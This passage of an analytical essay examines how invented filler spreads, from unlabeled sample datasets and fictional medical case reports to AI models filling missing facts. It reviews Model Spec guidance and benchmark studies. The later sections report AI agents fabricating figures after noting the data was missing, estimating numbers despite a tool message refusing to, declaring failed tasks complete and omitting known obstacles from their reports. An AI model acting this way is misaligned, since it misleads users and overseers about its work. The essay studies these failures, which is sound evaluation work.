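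A visible label may not help either. The creator of another Kaggle dataset, a folder of faces called "droopy", wrote that it was for educational purposes. It contains several pictures of Sylvester Stallone, including one as Rambo. Researchers still used it to train a system for detecting strokes and published the result in *Scientific Reports*, which later added a warning to the article.

### Teaching cases without a label

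For 25 years, the journal *Paediatrics & Child Health* published short articles that opened with an invented patient case and went on to learning points for doctors. The journal says it meant the cases as teaching vignettes, much like the trainer's report with the wrong churn rate, but Medical Brief reports that nothing in the articles identified the cases as fictional.

Retraction Watch's *A medical journal says the case reports it has published* traces the discovery to an article in *The New Yorker* about "Baby boy blue", a 2010 case in which an infant showed signs of opioid exposure through breast milk. His mother was taking a painkiller that contained codeine. A co-author admitted that the case was made up, and the journal then added corrections to 138 articles.

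Its editor, Joan Robinson, argued in AusDoc's *Medical journal acknowledges 138 case reports were works of fiction* that almost all the cases described well-known conditions, for which a single case "would not generate any interest or ever be cited". This is a reasonable defence of most teaching examples, since an invented child with a textbook illness adds nothing to what doctors already know. But it fails for cases like the codeine one, because readers could take a single infant as evidence of a danger.

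The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *‘Deeply troubling’* found more than 2,000 academic papers that had cited the fictional cases or based some of their content on them. The number probably overstates how many researchers the invented patients misled. The learning points included genuine statistics, according to the Retraction Watch report as quoted in a forum thread titled *functionally indistinguishable from fabrication in the scientific record*, so some researchers may have cited the cases only for those. More worryingly, according to the same thread, the copies on PubMed Central, a free archive where many people read medical papers, had no label either. The journal now says it will state in the body of each new case report that the case is fictional, so the statement should appear wherever the full text is copied.

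### Labels inside the data

Defenders of sample datasets can accept all of this and reply that the fault was in the labelling. A careful author can label the data itself, naming the file, the columns and the source so that nobody who opens the table could mistake it for real data. The file of 200 customers might be called "INVENTED_customers.csv", with customer codes from FAKE-001 to FAKE-200. These codes make each record marked filler, while a warning on the download page leaves the rows looking real.

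IBM made up 1,470 employees to demonstrate its Watson Analytics software, which could show, for example, how far people in each job lived from work and whether they left. On a web page, IBM called the table "a fictional data set created by IBM data scientists". The same wording appears in modeldata's *Job attrition*, the help page for a copy that comes with an add-on for the statistics language R. Posit Academy's *IBM HR Analytics*, a teaching page, also says that IBM synthesised the data, but then defines attrition as whether an employee "has left IBM".

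Other copies have weaker labels. The help page for *empAttrition* in qeML, a different R add-on, describes the data only as "IBM data from Kaggle" and gives a link. MaRDI's *IBM Employee Attrition Data* (2022), an entry in a German portal for mathematical research data, describes the table as data on employees "that stay and leave". Geddam (2026), in *Quantum Modelling*, made clean, noisy and imbalanced versions of the table to compare conventional and quantum machine learning, and cites the Kaggle user who uploaded it. None of this shows that anyone took the employees for real people, and comparing algorithms is a fair use of invented records. But a student who starts from qeML has to follow the link to learn that the records are invented, which the first R add-on states outright.

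The AI Governance Lab's *Datasheet — RetainIQ Training Data (IBM HR Attrition)*, written for a course, fills in a standard questionnaire about the IBM table because no official datasheet exists. It uses "not documented" as an abstain option where the original source gives no answer. Those who named clinics in Bangladesh could have written the same.

Labels inside the table last longer than labels beside it, but ordinary work with data removes those as well:

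| Where the label is | How it gets lost |
|---|---|
| Download page or accompanying note | Someone emails only the file |
| File name | Someone renames the file or loads it into a database |
| A "source" column that says "invented" in every row | A cleaning step deletes it, because a column with one value can't help a model predict anything |
| Column names, such as "fake_tickets" | Someone tidies them up for a chart |
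| Customer codes, such as FAKE-001 | Someone calculates a mean |
| Category names, such as "Sample Basic" | Someone adds the categories together |

*Stroke Prediction* is a Kaggle table of 15,000 records that also appears on an Indonesian college's data portal. The portal's description labels the data as synthetic, but the table itself has no such label. Its column names include "Patient ID", "Patient Name" and "Diagnosis", so a researcher who receives only the file sees what looks like a list of patients.

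If the data will end up in charts, the most useful place to mark it as sample data is in the category names, because the software prints them on the axis. Anyone who sees a bar marked "Sample Basic" on a slide can tell that the data isn't real. The added word also makes the names longer, which matters to a designer checking whether they fit.

Some invented values are realistic but still recognisable as fake. The organisations that run the internet's naming system reserve example.com for documentation, so an address such as marta@example.com will pass most checks on a sign-up form but can't belong to a customer. North American telephone companies likewise reserve a block of 555 numbers for fiction. No percentages are reserved in this way, so a churn rate of 4.2% looks the same whether it comes from 200 invented customers or 200 real ones. A prediction model trained on the invented customers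 also looks the same as one trained on the real ones.

Once someone has calculated a result, the label therefore has to come from whoever publishes it. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to require authors to report where their data came from, and *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) also recommends enforced systems for tracking the origin of data. Such rules depend on people reading what authors declare. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, posted two clearly fake studies of a skin condition she had invented, to see whether language models would treat it as real. According to Futurism, peer-reviewed journals soon published papers that cited the studies, and later retracted those papers.

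## Asking, omitting and marking: the options in between

A model drafting the third-quarter customer report has other options besides leaving the placeholder [CHURN RATE, Q3] or inventing a figure of 4.2%. It may be able to look the rate up or ask the user for it. It could also write the page so that the figure isn't needed, or invent one and label it as invented. Each of these options takes time, interrupts the user or makes the report less informative.

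The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public description of how it wants its models to behave, has guidance on all four. It is partly a list of aims, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow it.

### Looking the fact up

OpenAI tells its models to fill gaps from context or from trusted outside sources, such as a file search or the web, and to ask the user only if they are still unsure. Looking up a public fact may take a few seconds. In one example, where a user asks for the population of Paraguay, the model in the approved reply searches the web and gives an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, with its source. In the rejected reply, it gives the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as the current population. Neither number is invented, but they differ by more than 860,000, so a figure the model has looked up still needs a date and a source beside it.

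If a model can't access the company's records, earlier conversations may still help it fill in the churn rate. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news article about the October 2026 version of the spec, describes a user who wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group. The model should reuse the names of the group's three restaurants from past chats without asking again. This is safe for names, which rarely change, but a remembered churn rate could easily be from the wrong quarter.

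Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes another example from the new version, in which a model comparing job offers can rely on priorities the user mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows those assumptions and lets the user correct them. A similar remedy for the customer report might be to write "3.9% (from your message of 2 October)", so that the user can see at once if the figure is out of date.

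### Asking the user

A model can get the true figure by asking the person who has it, but waiting for an answer can delay the draft. OpenAI wants models to weigh how much a wrong assumption would matter against the inconvenience of asking. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the one in New York, answer, and invite a correction, rather than ask which Rochester they mean. But if someone asks for the roster of "the giants" and nothing shows which sport they follow, the model should ask.

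A question is worth asking, roughly, if the chance of a wrong assumption multiplied by the harm it would do outweighs the trouble of asking. By that test, asking for the churn rate is clearly better than inventing it, because a guess to one decimal place will nearly always be wrong and an investor may rely on it.

Asking a question and leaving a placeholder are more closely matched. The user has to supply the churn rate either way, but a placeholder gives them a draft to read in the meantime. Asking works better when the answer would change the rest of the page. If churn rose sharply, for example, the report needs a paragraph about why, and asking first lets the model plan for it.

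In one of the spec's examples, a user wants help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. OpenAI prefers a reply that asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or both, and whether there are any memories or qualities to mention. It rejects a reply that drafts a card beginning "My Dearest [Husband's Name]" and then describes the laughter, joy and challenges the couple have shared.

OpenAI explains this preference by saying that "a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation", which is mostly a criticism of the text after the name, not of the brackets. The preferred reply doesn't even ask for the husband's name. The user could add it in seconds, but the rest of the card still wouldn't be about this marriage. Similarly, asking the manager what changed for customers this quarter might improve the report more than asking for the exact churn rate.

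The example also fits awkwardly with OpenAI's surrounding advice, which is that a model should typically "take a stab" at a request and mention what further information would help, asking questions while it works if it can. A short card with a question underneath would have followed this advice, and so would a customer report with two placeholders and a question about what changed.

The card appears in the October 2025 version but may not be in the current one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't mention it in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values. Infobae reports that this version drops most of the detailed advice on style, but the card illustrated a rule about asking questions rather than style. The new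 version seems to keep that rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, called the new and previous texts "philosophically and practically similar" and noted that models should still seek clarification when they need it.

Too many questions can annoy people and make them careless. OpenAI warns that trivial questions waste the user's time, and that someone who has to confirm every small step may start approving everything automatically. A manager who wanted one page and got nine questions might answer the last few with "whatever you think". The model would still lack the details it asked for, but would seem to have permission to guess them.

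The newer version includes a case where one question is enough. In Clubic's account, a user has told the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate fondant, the model checks once and places the order if they confirm. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask.

### When nobody is there to answer

Suppose the company has an AI agent write the report overnight. If the agent stops to ask for the churn rate, the job waits until someone wakes up. If it is writing a report for each of 300 branches, it may have 300 questions. And if another program will read the output, a question in place of a number could make that program fail.

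OpenAI encourages clarifying questions only in interactive settings. When a program will use the output, the model should produce what the developer requested, in the exact format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. In one example, a developer wants code translated from Python into JavaScript, with nothing else in the reply. The approved reply assumes the code will run in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and says so in a comment on the first line instead of asking the developer.

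That comment stays with the code when someone copies the file. A numeric field for churn can't hold a comment, so it needs an abstain option instead. Developers can also let the model ask the user a question, as in another of OpenAI's examples, which includes a function the model can call to do so.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) goes further, describing agents as "expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Making a choice the user left open is different from filling in a missing fact, though the quoted wording could be read as permitting both. If a user hasn't said whether they mind changing planes, an agent can resolve the question by booking a non-stop flight, but it can't establish last quarter's churn rate by picking a number.

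In the March account, OpenAI also describes truthfulness as a default that only explicit instructions can override, which supports this reading. "Write our third-quarter report" isn't an instruction to make things up. Still, the account doesn't distinguish choices from facts, and an agent that has learned to fill in details without asking might fill in both.

A case in the October 2026 version is closer to invented filler. A user tells the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but customer service will waive it only for bereaved passengers. Clubic reports that the agent may not invent a death in the family and must instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This may be one of them, since few people would defend inventing a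 death. An agent that fills one empty cell in a table of 40 with a plausible average is doing something similar, but it looks much more like ordinary tidying.

An agent can ask about missing facts before it starts work. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes flights, a hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for approval before booking anything. An agent writing the customer report could ask in the afternoon where the company records churn and what to do if the system is down. It won't foresee every missing fact, so it will sometimes have to leave a placeholder, and it should then leave the report as a draft. An unfinished report sent to investors is hard to take back, and OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that agents should minimize.

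### Leaving the fact out

OpenAI tells models to omit nonessential details they are unsure of. In the customer report, the model could drop the testimonial and few readers would miss it. Omitting it takes none of the user's time and leaves nothing to fill in. Dropping the churn rate would do more harm, because that figure may be the main reason anyone opens the report.

Removing the figure doesn't help if the claim stays, as in "Churn stayed low in the third quarter", and "low" is harder to disprove than 4.2%. A sentence like "Churn is the share of customers who left during the quarter" doesn't need the fact, because it is true whatever the churn was, but investors learn nothing about the company from it.

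Even OpenAI can see plain sentences of this kind as poor work, and in one example it prefers invented filler. In the spec's section on creativity, a user wants a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI rejects "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" because it only repeats what the user provided. The approved reply offers several tweets, one of which advertises "cookies, croissants, cronuts, and choux cakes", though the user never said that the bakery sells cronuts. The model introduces that tweet as an option for highlighting some of the bakery's best pastries, which hints that the list is a suggestion, but the hint is lost when the user copies only the tweet.

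Omission can also hide that something is missing. A report without a testimonial gives no sign that the model considered including one. OpenAI considers a model to be lying by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. Dropping a testimonial without telling the user probably doesn't count, but dropping the churn rate might if the user then assumes the report is complete.

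The model can deal with this by listing in the chat what it left out. A colleague who receives only the page won't see the list and may not realise the report is incomplete, but they won't read a false figure either.

### Marking the invention

Some tasks need a number, and for those the model can openly invent one. OpenAI allows falsehoods where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth. Its example is a user who wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the approved reply says the Ministry of Finance reported a fall in unemployment to 2.3%. When a user asks for a sample report, this test leads to much the same result as Anthropic's idea of performative assertions.

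The satirical statistic has no label. The user knows it is a joke, and readers of the article probably will too, but the sentence on its own looks like news. By default, OpenAI's models aren't supposed to mislead third parties either, so a label makes sense when the text is likely to be shared.

Marking a figure as invented is different from hedging it. OpenAI recommends round numbers and ranges when a model is unsure of a quantity, so a model can say that over 100 species of large animals died out in the last ice age, but it shouldn't say 127. That works if the model has some evidence. Readers would take "about 4%" as an estimate of the company's churn, when nobody had made one. Writing "4.2% (example figure)" is more honest, even though the number is more precise. OpenAI also ranks giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong one, which is another reason to prefer a placeholder to "about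 4%".

The position of a label matters at least as much as its wording. If a model is uncertain about a large part of a reply, OpenAI lets it put the warning near that part or at the end. Either may work in a chat, but people copy single sentences out of documents and may leave the warning behind.

| Form of marking | What is left when someone copies only the churn sentence | How it can still fail |
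|---|---|---|
| "4.2% (example figure)" | The figure and its label | Someone deletes the label to tidy the sentence |
| "4.2%*", with a note at the foot | The figure and an unexplained asterisk | The reader ignores the asterisk |
| "All figures are illustrative" at the top | An ordinary-looking 4.2% | The notice is no longer true once the user replaces some of the figures |
| "00.0%" | A visibly unreal value | A spreadsheet changes it to 0.0% |
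| "Company A" as the customer | The stand-in name, if it is in the same sentence | It looks like a real customer who wants to stay anonymous |

A notice at the top takes one line and doesn't disturb the layout, so it is the easiest to add. But even for someone who reads it, the notice becomes less useful as the user replaces the filler. After the user has replaced three of eight figures, a colleague can't tell from it which five are still made up.

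Visibly unreal values avoid this, but readers have to recognise them as unreal. A churn rate of 142% is impossible, since no more than 100% of customers can leave, whereas 0.0% could be a real and very good result. The 142% figure also takes up the same four characters as 4.2%. It would stay recognisable when copied and would work in a spreadsheet, although it would stretch the axis of a chart. For the testimonial, "Example Company" is safer than "Company A", because businesses often publish real case studies without naming the customer.

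A label beside each figure stays with it when the text is copied and works for any value, but it makes the page harder to read. Adding "(example figure)" after "4.2%" lengthens it from four characters to 21, which may not fit in a dashboard tile. "e.g. 4.2%" adds only five characters, but a reader in a hurry could miss the "e.g."

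## What models do when a fact is missing

A model must first treat the churn rate as missing before it can insert a bracketed placeholder, ask for the rate or leave it out. In 2026 tests, one model admitted the gap almost every time when answering in sentences, but always invented something when filling in a form with required fields and no option to abstain. In other tests, some AI agents wrote down that they lacked a fact and then invented it.

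### Why a gap tends to get filled

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the preceding text. In the reports it learned from, the words "Our churn rate for the third quarter was" nearly always come before a number, because companies publish finished reports rather than drafts with gaps. A number is a likely continuation even when the model has no basis for choosing one. A bracketed placeholder in the user's notes may not prevent this. The model can treat "[cite]" as a request to supply a citation, which is how invented references got into a 2024 court filing by the Stanford researcher Jeff Hancock.

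Later training changes how likely a model is to invent a missing fact. Developers train chat models to admit when they don't know something, and also to produce exactly the format a user or program asks for. These two aims conflict when the format has no place for the admission.

Software often asks a model for its answer in JSON, a text format that works like a web form. It has named fields, and a schema sets out what each field may contain. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing. At each step they remove every token that the schema forbids and rescale the probabilities of the rest:

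*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (sum of *p* over all permitted tokens)

Suppose a model is filling in a churn field and gives a 90% chance to "null", the JSON word for no value, 6% to a number starting with 4, and 4% to a number starting with 3. If the schema permits only numbers, the software drops "null" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.1, so they become 60% and 40%. The model then always enters a number, although without the restriction it would have entered "null" 90% of the time.

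Many developers describe the schema in the prompt but don't enforce it. The model can then still reply that it has no figure, and whether it does depends on its training.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this with questions that nobody could answer. He wrote 40 social media posts and gave each one engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no text from any reply. The model had to report how people were reacting. It saw the same post and the same question in three formats:

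- free text of two to four sentences
- a form with an abstain option in every field (either "insufficient evidence" or null)
- a form with required fields, which asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation, with no abstain option

Nine of the thirteen models were small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The other four came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction, mostly over 40 trials per format.

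| Model | Free text | Form with abstain option | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (refused all 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (refused 39 of 53) |
| Gemma 4 26B (open-weight) | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Eight other open-weight models | 65–100% | 92–100% | 100% |

The difference was clearest in GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in only one of 40 free-text trials but did so every time it was given the required fields. For example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The post was the same, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference. GPT-5.5 could also have refused, because the software didn't enforce the schema in this part of the test.

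Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to make things up. That fits GPT-5.5 much better than the open-weight models, which on average invented a reaction in 91% of their free-text answers, so the form could hardly make them worse. The free-text figures are also less certain, because another language model had to judge those answers, whereas a simple program could score the forms. Some people would say that 12,400 likes are weak evidence of approval, which would make "positive" a careless inference more than an invention, but that argument doesn't apply to the invented themes and quotations.

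The three Claude models behaved quite differently. Haiku refused every required form and explained in prose why it couldn't fill it in honestly, yet it invented a reaction in more than half its answers in the other two formats, where an honest answer was easy to give. Sonnet nearly always invented one. Opus rarely did in any format, and it refused most of the required forms. Usman takes this as evidence that resistance comes from training, not size. The test didn't examine how Anthropic trained the models, but it does show that users can't tell from a model's maker whether it will invent a reaction.

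Refusing is honest, but a program that expects a completed form will treat the refusal as an error. If an agent were writing 300 branch reports overnight, a model like Haiku might produce none, and one like GPT-5.5 might produce 300 that contain invented figures. In Usman's main test, only GPT-5.5 with the abstain option produced no inventions and no broken forms.

### Fields with no room for a caveat

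Usman also wrote 20 customer support tickets and gave them to GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models. Each ticket included details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The models had to fill in a form with the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation.

GPT-5.5 again invented something in 0% of free-text answers, 0% of forms with an abstain option and 100% of forms with required fields. But it didn't invent everything the form asked for:

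| Required field | What the field accepts | Forms in which GPT-5.5 invented the content |
|---|---|---|
| Customer sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Any text | 0 of 20 |

The model wrote "no quote available" in the quotation field, which it could do because the field accepted any text. (Usman writes in the abstract that GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard, but these counts contradict that.) The sentiment field accepted only the values on its list, so the model chose "frustrated" based on the high priority and three earlier contacts.

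The Claude models invented nothing about these customers in any format, even though Sonnet had made up the mood of a crowd in 90% of the required forms. When the tickets did include a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just avoiding the form. Usman suggests that safety training may make models more careful about one person's words than about public opinion, and points out that a request for a verbatim quotation makes the invention unusually obvious. A model that leaves a gap for a missing testimonial may still invent a missing statistic.

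Instead of the required form, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, which Usman hadn't expected. The JSON gave a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. The program would still have rejected this reply, but a developer could easily change the program to recognise it, which makes the reply a kind of explicit placeholder for software.

Usman didn't test templates for reports or slides, but these also contain both free-text fields and fields that restrict what can be entered. The placeholder [CHURN RATE, Q3] fits in a sentence in a word-processor document, but not in a spreadsheet column that accepts only numbers, in the data behind a chart, or in a drop-down list that offers "positive", "neutral" and "negative". A model filling in a slide deck might therefore leave a placeholder for a testimonial but invent the values for the chart beside it, and the visible placeholder would make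 those values look more trustworthy.

Template designers can prevent some of this. They can add "not known" to every fixed list, let number fields stay empty with a note in the next column, and ask for "up to three" customer benefits instead of three. Usman recommends an automatic check that flags any required field with a fixed list and no option to abstain.

Placeholders in free-text fields need some care too. If slide software prints whatever is in the quotation field in large type between quotation marks, "no quote available" will appear on the slide as if a customer had said it, but someone is likely to notice the mistake.

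### When an abstain option or an instruction helps

Adding an abstain option had a decisive effect on GPT-5.5 but very little on most of the open-weight models. Eight of the nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, did so in 60%, down from 100% when the fields were required, so Usman overstates the result when he writes that all nine ignored the option.

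He then ran five of the open-weight models with an enforced schema in which the abstain option was always among the permitted tokens. In 40 trials each, none of them used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two used it, 12 times in total, for a fourth field about how controversial the post was. In a typical case, the model labeled the sentiment positive, listed three themes, gave a made-up quotation of a reaction, and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy.

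Usman thinks the models noticed the option but didn't use it when that meant giving no answer. But these five models had also described a reaction in 82% to 100% of their free-text answers, where they were free to say it was unknown. A simpler explanation may be that they took the likes as a sign of approval and never treated the reaction as missing, in which case an abstain option wouldn't help.

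Telling the model not to guess had mixed results. Usman added an instruction that forbade inferring sentiment and required the model to say so if there was no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the free-text task, this cut inventions from 39% to 4%. With required fields, four of the six models he tried invented reactions just as often as before, including GPT-5.5, which invented one every time. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by entering null in every field, although the form hadn't offered null as an answer. Opus didn't invent reactions with or without the instruction.

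Usman ran only ten trials per model for this comparison. GPT-5.5 made something up in all ten, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction might help it a little but clearly doesn't solve the problem.

An instruction worked far better in a small November 2026 study of answers in ordinary prose. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave models reference material and a three-part question. The material often covered only one or two of the parts. In one scenario, a student asks a university whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English score they need, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The study paired each of five such scenarios with six different selections of material, making 30 cases with 40 uncovered parts in total. Each model answered every case five times.

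Mohammadi designed the incomplete selections to encourage guessing by the model. In a scenario about UK visas, one selection says that applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same healthcare entitlement as they do. It doesn't say what the surcharge covers, but a reader could easily conclude that healthcare is free once it has been paid.

When the prompt only supplied the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71% of the question parts that the material didn't cover, and the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and, where that didn't cover a part of the question, to "say so for that part instead of answering it from your own knowledge". Haiku's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. A language model judged the answers. When Mohammadi repeated the scoring with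 a stronger judge, Haiku's rates changed to 85% and 2%, which is still a large drop.

The 71% does not exactly measure how often models invent facts, because the judge counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true. The questions concerned public matters such as visa rules, which a model could have learned in training, and the original prompt did not tell the models to ignore what they knew. A model would have no such knowledge of a company's unpublished churn rate. The study is better evidence that models habitually answer every part of a question unless told they may leave a part out.

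The added sentence had side effects. Llama began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the material covered, much like leaving a placeholder for a figure the user had already supplied. Both models also tended to state things more firmly than the material did. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the score needed is 6.5. The first judge found unsupported additions in 2% of the covered parts of Haiku's instructed answers, but the stronger judge found them in 17%. Neither percentage is very reliable, because when Mohammadi labelled 30 parts himself without seeing the verdicts, he agreed with one judge on only 20 and the other on only 22. Still, an instruction to leave gaps evidently doesn't guarantee that the surrounding text is accurate.

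The instruction in Mohammadi's test worked because a model could obey it by writing one more sentence. Usman's instruction failed with required fields because the form had no abstain option, so a model could obey it only by breaking the form's rules. Usman's results support this explanation, because his instruction also worked well in free text.

Usman thinks models usually fill in the form instead of abstaining because developers train them to treat formats as a strict rule and abstention as a preference. That is plausible, and training on what users like may have a similar effect, but he didn't test his explanation. It is also a little unfair to compare the two studies directly, because Haiku, which responded perfectly to Mohammadi's sentence, had refused to fill in any of Usman's required forms without any instruction, and it wasn't among the six models in his instruction test.

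A sentence such as "put a bracketed placeholder wherever I haven't given you the figure" takes almost no effort to add and will probably help a lot with a template written in prose. If the template is a form, someone has to change the form first. One successful trial isn't much reassurance in either case. In some earlier runs, Mohammadi turned off the random variation in the models' answers, yet one case received the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite answer in all three runs six days later.

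### Agents that noticed the gap and filled it

Agents can search for a missing fact, so they have more chances than chatbots to find it or to discover that it isn't there. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model or a client deck. Bankers wrote the tasks from their own experience, along with about 150 grading criteria for each. A task took bankers five hours on average. The agents could search company filings and market data but were not meant to use the open internet. An AI grader checked the finished files, and its verdicts matched those of human bankers 88% of the time.

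In one task, a user asked an agent running GPT-5.4 for a table comparing several drugs, including eblasakimab from ASLAN Pharmaceuticals, with footnotes naming the trials and sources. When a filing was unavailable, the agent wrote that it still needed "a firmer source" to "avoid leaning only on memory". It looked for a list of the company's filings and got an empty one. It then wrote specific clinical results for the drug into the program that built the slides.

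Lau and colleagues note that the agent could have left those cells blank or written that the data was unavailable. A slide accepts any text, so the format allowed an honest answer, unlike Usman's sentiment field. The user's demand for a complete table with sources seems to have been enough to make the agent fill them. This is harder to excuse than the small models' cases, because those models may never have recognised a gap, whereas this agent had described the problem.

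The researchers sorted the GPT-5.4 agent's failures by type. In 13% of them, the agent replaced missing data with made-up figures, such as offer prices and estimates of the savings from a merger. That is a share of the failures, so it doesn't show how many of the 100 tasks ended with an invented figure. Faulty code and formulas accounted for 41% of the failures, and giving up on a search too soon accounted for 18%. One agent preparing a sheet on a company's bonds tried to download five filings but got only one, kept repeating the failed requests, and then declared the task complete.

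*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* gives a better idea of how often agents invent results. This is the study with the agent that made up average weight gains while pooling published trials. Its web tool had returned the message "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers", but the agent estimated them anyway. It recorded its assumptions in code comments, which someone reading only the report wouldn't see.

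The researchers built the test by turning published papers into 100 research tasks and withholding the papers' findings. They ran eight combinations of a model and agent software once on each task, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge then checked each run's report, logs, code and data for 45 kinds of failure. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs.

| Kind of failure | Lowest, out of 100 runs | Highest, out of 100 runs |
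|---|---|---|
| Made-up results, tables or charts | 3 (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5) | 36 (Qwen 3.7 Max) |
| Made-up citations or data of untraceable origin | 13 (GLM-5.2) | 61 (GPT-5 mini) |

The invented trial data belongs in the first row, as a borderline example. Invention was much rarer in the strongest systems, which suggests that better models will do less of it. But other unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. In 72% of the runs, for instance, the agent described a method that its code didn't carry out. A user who switches to a stronger model might therefore see fewer invented figures but still be unable to trust its account of where the figures came from.

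As in the drug table, agents often seem to notice a problem without acting on it. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then reported its conclusion unchanged, though most of those flaws weren't missing facts.

Agents can also leave their own placeholders in finished work. An agent running GLM-5.2 had to record the weakest point of its study and wrote "To be filled in Stage F after re-reading report.md." Stage F was its final review, but the agent delivered the file with that sentence still in it.

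### Models released since September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since most of these tests, and OpenAI has found related problems in its own. In September it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task got difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. A similar trade-off may apply to missing facts, since a model that learns to push past every obstacle may be less likely to stop and report that a fact is missing.

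GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. According to their system card, OpenAI's report on its safety testing, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The word "known" suggests that the models had run into the obstacle and didn't report it. This omission removes one of the user's best warnings, though it isn't the same as inventing something to get round the obstacle. If the billing file wouldn't open and the model doesn't mention it, a manager has no particular reason to doubt a churn rate of 4.2%.

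OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the company also trained Astra to follow users' templates more closely. This could help if a template tells the model to leave a bracketed placeholder for any figure it doesn't have. But following the template more closely could also make the model more likely to invent a figure when a number field is required, as it apparently did with GPT-5.5.

One newer test, Harvey LAB-AA, does penalise invention directly. It gives a model a legal assignment and a set of documents. On its main measure, work with a serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation, gets no credit. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is encouraging, but the assignments mainly test whether a model can find facts in the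 documents, and much less whether it admits that a fact is missing. A submission must also meet every requirement of the brief, so a draft with an honest gap could fail just like one with an invented citation.

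## What users prefer, and what training on their preferences rewards

Nobody seems to have published an experiment asking people whether they prefer a draft with placeholders or the same draft with invented details. The existing evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that compared other things.

In the closest study, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people in the US each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health and law. Some of the AI's answers were true and some were false, and most participants also saw a few refusals, such as "I'm unable to answer that question." True answers scored about three-quarters of a point higher than false ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. Refusals scored far lower than either, averaging about 1.2 when they had no explanation. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true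 ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

When there were only two refusals, giving a reason, such as not having found enough information, raised satisfaction with them to 1.9. With four, satisfaction rose only to 1.4, and that rise could be due to chance. This mildly supports using few placeholders and giving a reason for each. Refusals also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate. If people read drafts the same way, nine placeholders may not make a tenth, invented figure much more believable.

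But a refusal gives the user nothing, whereas a report with [CHURN RATE, Q3] in it is mostly written. The participants also had no use for the answers, so believing a false one did them no harm. For both reasons, users probably find placeholders more acceptable than these scores suggest.

### Effort saved

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people who handle email at work to make 750 choices between pairs of emails, each time picking the one they would rather have AI draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Effort influenced their preferences most, with a correlation of about 0.6, while urgency had no correlation.

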